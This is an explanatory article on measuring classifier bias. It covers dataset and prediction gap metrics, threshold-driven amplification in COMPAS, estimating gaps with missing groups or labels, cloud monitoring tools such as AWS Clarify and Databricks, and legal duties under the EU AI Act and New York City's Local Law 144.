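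| Model | Average of recall and specificity | Recall difference | DPPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Support vector classifier | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.63 |

Choosing the random forest would halve the recall difference but lower accuracy by two points. Nobody could have predicted this from any dataset metric. In a more extreme case, when all of group d's positive labels in COMPAS were flipped, the support vector classifier rejected everyone, so its gaps were zero even though the label bias was at its maximum.

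In larger networks, bias also depends on the architecture. Hosseini and colleagues found the least bias in two convolutional networks, ResNet and XceptionNet, and the most in two transformer-based models, ViT and CLIP. The transformers were often at least as accurate, so choosing a model by accuracy alone could increase bias.

In these experiments, retraining the same type of model with another random seed changed DPPL less than switching to another type did. For Adult, DPPL had a standard deviation of 0.01 over the ten repetitions. Drawing a different test set of about 4,500 people would cause that much variation by itself. For the German credit data, the standard deviation was 0.13, but each test set has only about 19 people aged 25 or under, and chance differences between such small groups would account for most of that variation.

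A team can also make use of the variation between training runs, which is lost when results are averaged. Hays and colleagues search for less discriminatory models by retraining many times and keeping a model with a small gap and good accuracy. A forecast from the dataset describes at best a typical model, not the atypical one that such a search deliberately selects.

### When a model amplifies the gap

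A model amplifies a dataset's gap if DPPL has the same sign as DPL and a larger magnitude. COMPAS is the clearest case in Ceccon and colleagues' results. The share of defendants who did not reoffend was 13 percentage points higher among White defendants than among Black defendants, and the gap in the logistic regression's predictions was 26 points.

A model with equal error rates across groups can't amplify a gap between them, so this model's error rates must have differed. Among people who did not reoffend, white defendants were 17 points more likely to get the favourable prediction. The published averages imply that among people who did reoffend, the difference was about 29 points.

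Thresholds are a likely explanation. Among white defendants, 61% did not reoffend, compared with 48% of Black defendants, so the two rates are on either side of 50%. If a model has little information about individuals, it gives most people a score near the average for people like them. A threshold of 0.5, the usual default, then puts many white defendants just above it and many Black defendants just below. The crime data also has base rates on either side of 50%, and its gap grew from 0.55 to 0.62. In the other six comparisons, both rates are on the same side, and DPPL was about equal to DPL or smaller in all but the skin photographs.

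An analyst can check for this risk before training by comparing the two base rates with the planned threshold. A modest DPL deserves more suspicion if the threshold falls between the base rates and the features predict the label poorly.

### Using a dataset metric as a warning

Suppose a regulator allowed a DPPL of up to 0.10, and a company checked DPL against that limit instead to save time. The company would judge six of the eight unaltered comparisons correctly. It would needlessly investigate the German credit model (DPL 0.15, DPPL 0.06), which would do little harm. But it would also approve the skin-photograph model (DPL 0.09, DPPL 0.15), which exceeds the regulator's limit.

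A false clearance is more serious than a false alarm because nobody checks the model and its bias harms patients, whereas a false alarm only leads someone to run the model and find no problem. DPL is therefore useful for deciding which models and groups to test first when a team has dozens of them, but models with a low DPL still need testing.

A small group share is a reason to find more test records for that group. A high proxy AUC is a reason to check a sample of group d's labels by hand, because strong proxies cause harm when those labels are wrong.

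## Measuring when data, model or labels are missing

So far the analyst has had a dataset, a model, everyone's group and everyone's label. In practice, a company may buy a model without its training data, or a bank may wait a year to learn who repaid. Some metrics are still available in each case:

| What is missing | What an analyst can still compute |
|---|---|
| Training data | Post-training metrics, on records the analyst supplies |
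| The model | Pre-training metrics, and DPPL if someone recorded the model's decisions |
| Each person's group | Estimates of the metrics, with an error that may be large |
| Labels that have not arrived yet | Class imbalance, DPPL and the disparate impact ratio |
| Labels for rejected people | The same three, and the precision of acceptances |

### No training data

A college that buys a finished admissions model can run it on its own 300 labelled applicants and compute every post-training metric. It can also compute DPL for those applicants, but this describes the college's labels, not the labels used to train the model. If DPPL is large, the college can't check whether the vendor's training data had the same gap.

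A general language model prompted to classify people is a more extreme case, because there may never have been a labelled dataset for the task. The prompt is also part of the classifier, since changing it can change the model's predictions.

Gregio, Pons and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fairness in LLMs Through Testing-Time Adversaries*, asked two of Meta's open models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, whether defendants in the COMPAS data would reoffend within two years. They used eight prompts, each with four worked examples, and measured the gaps between Black and white defendants in selection rate, accuracy, precision and error rates. The gaps were on average 55% larger for Llama 3 than for Llama 2. For Llama 3, an instruction to be unbiased about race reduced the gaps, while a prompt whose examples all linked Black defendants with reoffending increased them.

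Gregio and colleagues conclude that larger models are more biased, but two models of nearly the same size can't establish that. Meta also trained the two differently and on different amounts of data. Some of the gap probably comes from the records, because each prompt included the defendant's COMPAS score, which averaged 6.16 for Black defendants and 3.74 for white ones. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are better evidence that prompts matter than of how biased current models are. Zhang and Chu's larger model had a gap of only 0.057 between the sexes on its employment task.

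The examples in a prompt are a small labelled dataset, so pre-training metrics apply to them. If a prompt shows two Black defendants who reoffended and two white defendants who didn't, its DPL is 1, the maximum. Balancing the examples before running the prompt is worthwhile, although it doesn't guarantee balanced predictions.

Gregio and colleagues also test individual answers. They change attributes such as race in a record, query the model again, and calculate how often the new answers match the original. If too few match, they reverse the original answer, which improved Llama 3's fairness metrics by up to 27 percentage points. The method can go wrong if there is only one altered version. For example, if the model predicts reoffending for a Black defendant but not for an otherwise identical white one, each answer disagrees with its altered version. The method then reverses both, and the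 white defendant gets the worse prediction.

A user should test a language model on private records where possible. COMPAS and Adult have been on the internet for years, so the model may have seen their labels in training. The user should also test with the exact prompt planned for real decisions and count unusable answers for each group, because an application without a clear answer may be delayed or rejected.

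### No model, or no access to it

Before a model exists, only the dataset can be measured. DPL is then the most useful warning, particularly if the planned threshold falls between the two groups' base rates.

If a model's owner won't let an analyst run it, recorded decisions may be enough to compute DPPL. The analyst should find out whether the records show the model's decisions or final decisions made by staff. A DPPL computed from final decisions is still useful, but it doesn't describe the model. Suppose the college's model accepts 50 Floridians and staff later turn down 15 of them. The final selection rate is then 35% for both states, so the DPPL computed from the college's records is zero, although the model's own DPPL is −0.15.

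### No record of people's groups

Many organisations don't record race or other sensitive attributes. An analyst can estimate them from proxies, such as names, that often reveal a person's group (Ceccon et al.). Errors in these estimates carry over into the bias metric.

Suppose the college has no record of home state, and a helper model guesses it correctly for 80% of each group. It labels 180 people Californian, 160 of them correctly, and 120 people Floridian, 80 of them correctly. If its mistakes have nothing to do with who gets accepted, mixing the groups pulls their selection rates together:

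measured DPPL = (share of "Californians" who are Californian + share of "Floridians" who are Floridian − 1) × true DPPL

Here the multiplier is 0.889 + 0.667 − 1 = 0.556, so the college would measure a gap of −0.083 instead of −0.15. An analyst who knows the two shares, for example from a survey of a few hundred applicants, can divide the measured gap by the multiplier to recover the true gap.

The correction fails if the mistakes are related to the decisions, which is likely when the helper and the admissions model use the same features. The worst cases are easy to calculate:

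| Whom the helper misplaces | Measured DPPL |
|---|---|
| 40 accepted Californians and 20 rejected Floridians | −0.58 |
| People unrelated to the decisions | −0.08 |
| 40 rejected Californians and 20 accepted Floridians | +0.25 |

The helper is 80% accurate in every row, yet the last row reverses the direction of the bias. It can help to use probabilities instead of firm guesses, so that someone with a 70% chance of being Floridian counts as 0.7 of a Floridian. The result is right only if those probabilities add up to the true number of Floridians both among the accepted applicants and among all applicants. Checking this also requires a sample of people whose state is known.

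Asking people is better where the law allows it. European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not age or sex. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the EU AI Act, which permits the use of such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. Article 4a extends an earlier provision for providers of high-risk systems to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems.

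An organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, is inadequate for the purpose. It must protect the sensitive data, must not pass it to other parties, and must delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Being unable to share or keep the data could make outside audits and repeated measurements difficult.

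### Labels that arrive late

When a lender starts using a model, it knows whom the model approved but not who will repay. On the first day, it can compute DPPL and the disparate impact ratio, and it can use class imbalance to check whether the mix of applicants has changed since the test. It can't compute recall, precision or the other label-based metrics until it knows who repaid.

Early labels can mislead because a one-year loan may default after three months but counts as repaid only after a year. Suppose 10% of one-year loans in each group eventually default, at an even pace through the year. If group a's loans are all a year old and group d's are six months old, the lender will have seen 10% of group a's loans default but only 5% of group d's. Approvals would seem more reliable for group d, although both groups have the same eventual default rate. Comparing loans of the same age avoids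 this.

The lender also has to match each outcome to its prediction. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* describes doing this with an inference ID, a reference number attached to each prediction. If the lender saves the person's group, the model version and the threshold with the ID, it can calculate the bias metrics later.

### Clarify's drift check

A model's bias can change even if nobody alters the model. AWS's *Bias drift for models in production* gives the example of a house-price model trained when mortgage rates were different. In AWS's sample settings, the allowed range for DPPL is −0.1 to 0.1, and Clarify checks it every two days using the records from those two days. Clarify calculates a 95% bootstrap interval as the new value plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the resampled values, and raises an alert only if the whole interval lies outside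 the allowed range.

Under this rule, a small window can hide a large gap. The table applies the check to the college's selection rates, with the usual formula for the margin of error in place of resampling:

| Applicants in the window | DPPL | 95% interval | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | −0.15 | −0.27 to −0.03 | No |
| 3,000 | −0.15 | −0.19 to −0.11 | Yes |

With these selection rates, an alert requires about 1,700 applicants in one window. If 300 people applied in each two-day window, the college might never get an alert, even though the data from six windows combined would have triggered one.

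An overlap means that the data can't rule out an acceptable value. AWS interprets it as a sign that the true value is probably within the allowed range, but in the first row, the chance that the true DPPL lies within the range is only about one in five if all values were equally plausible beforehand.

Reporting three possible results would be clearer: the interval lies outside the range, it lies inside, or the data are inconclusive. With 300 applicants and equal selection rates of 40%, the interval would extend about 0.12 in each direction. That is too wide to fit inside a range of −0.1 to 0.1, so a window of 300 applicants could not show that the model met the limit.

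AWS's *Bias Drift Violations* describes a simpler comparison with a baseline, which is a value measured earlier. If the baseline DPPL is 0.2 and the new value is 0.1, there is no violation, because 0.1 is closer to zero. But a model that was biased at launch could stay at 0.2 forever without a violation, so someone needs to decide whether the baseline itself is acceptable.

### What current tools do

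AWS ran these checks through its Model Monitor service. It closed both Model Monitor and Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Bias Drift Analysis*. AWS now directs users to free monitoring code built around Evidently AI, an open-source tool. The code computes selection rates, true and false positive rates, precision and recall for each group, and can send an alert when a gap between groups crosses a threshold.

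The user has to choose that threshold, because AWS supplies default limits only for a model's overall performance, such as an accuracy of 0.80. In AWS's instructions, the gap is also compared directly with the threshold, so a team that wants Clarify's interval has to add it. Without an interval, a model that selects 40% of each group would show a gap of more than 0.1 in about a tenth of windows with 300 applicants. With a check every two days, that is about 17 false alerts a year. Clarify's rule would produce almost none but would also miss many real gaps.

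*Monitor fairness and bias for classification models*, from the data platform company Databricks, describes a similar check. The user defines a group with a condition such as "age < 25", and the software compares that group with everyone else. It reports gaps in precision, false positive rate, recall and selection rate, and users can set alerts on them. Only the gap in selection rates can be calculated before the labels arrive.

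### Labels only for accepted people

Some labels can never be observed, such as whether a person who was refused a bank loan would have repaid it. The college would have the same problem if its labels recorded who graduated instead of what the experts decided, because it would have labels only for the people it admitted.

Suppose the counts in the confusion matrices stay the same, but the college has labels only for the 70 Californians and 50 Floridians whom the model accepted. If an analyst drops everyone without a label, all the false negatives and true negatives disappear:

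| Metric | Everyone's labels: California, Florida | Accepted people's labels: California, Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.35, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.50 |
| Precision of acceptances | 0.71, 0.40 | 0.71, 0.40 |
| Recall | 0.83, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| False positive rate | 0.14, 0.38 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 0.85, 0.70 | 0.71, 0.40 |

Selection rates don't need labels, and precision needs them only for accepted people, so both remain correct. Measured recall is now 100% in every state for any model that accepts at least one suitable person from each, so it can't be used to compare states. California's true recall could be anywhere from 28%, if all 130 rejected Californians would have graduated, to 100%, if none would have.

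The same problem affects a new model tested on old records. The labelled data leaves out suitable people whom the previous process rejected, so the test can't show whether the new model would have found them.

The most reliable remedy is to accept a few people at random from those the model rejects. If the college admitted 26 of the 130 rejected Californians and 2 of them graduated, it would estimate 10 false negatives and a recall of 83%. With so few people, the true number of false negatives could plausibly be as low as 3 or as high as 25, which would mean a recall of 94% or 67%. A bank would lose money on some of the extra loans, and random acceptance would be irresponsible where a wrong decision could injure someone. Outcomes elsewhere, such as whether refused applicants repaid another lender, are cheaper but weaker evidence.

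### The EU AI Act

The law doesn't always require the most informative metrics. Article 10 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act is mainly about datasets. It requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, including of the groups the system will be used on. If a system wasn't trained on data, these duties apply only to the testing data.

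Pre-training metrics fit the duty in Article 10 most closely. Class imbalance, compared with an outside figure, helps assess whether the data are representative, while DPL and the strength of proxies help assess possible discrimination. However, the article doesn't name a metric or set a limit. Ceccon and colleagues complain that such rules leave practitioners unsure what evidence would be enough.

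The European Union postponed this duty in July 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring and college admissions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Article 4a, which permits the use of sensitive data to look for bias, already applies, so companies can prepare.

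### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City asks for post-training metrics under Local Law 144, which covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. The rules took effect on 5 July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The rule's text, in ETO AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, prohibits using a tool whose last bias audit is more than a year old.

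For tools that select people, the audit must report a selection rate and an impact ratio for each category of sex, of race or ethnicity, and of the two combined. The impact ratio here is a category's selection rate divided by that of the most selected category. For Californians under the college's model, it is 0.70, the same value Fairlearn would report. The employer must publish the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio. The calculation doesn't use labels, so a tool that picked people at random would score very well on this measure.

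According to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), an audit can use the employer's historical data, test data or, in some cases, other employers' data. The law firm Seyfarth notes that an employer relying on test data must explain why it didn't use historical data and how it obtained the test data. This explanation matters because a tool's selection rates can differ between applicant pools.

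According to Ogletree, another law firm, auditors may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, though they must justify the exclusion and still report the category's size and selection rate. A minimum number of people would be a better threshold. Under the 2% rule, an auditor would have to include six people in a sample of 200 (3%) but could leave out 1,900 people in a sample of 100,000 (1.9%).

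Bias audits can also lack group data. The National Law Review reports that the published results must state how many people the audit left out because their category was unknown. The impact ratios describe only the people who disclosed their group, which is a bigger problem when many were left out.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Illinois regulates the outcome more directly. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

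Even a properly conducted audit can miss discrimination. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role. Combining different jobs in one calculation is one way this could happen, as in this invented example:

| Job | Group a selected | Group d selected | Group d's rate divided by group a's |
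|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 (60%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Office | 60 of 300 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Both | 120 of 400 (30%) | 130 of 400 (32.5%) | 1.08 |

Group d has the lower selection rate for each job but a slightly higher one overall, which is another instance of Simpson's paradox. An auditor can detect it by calculating the impact ratio for each job separately.
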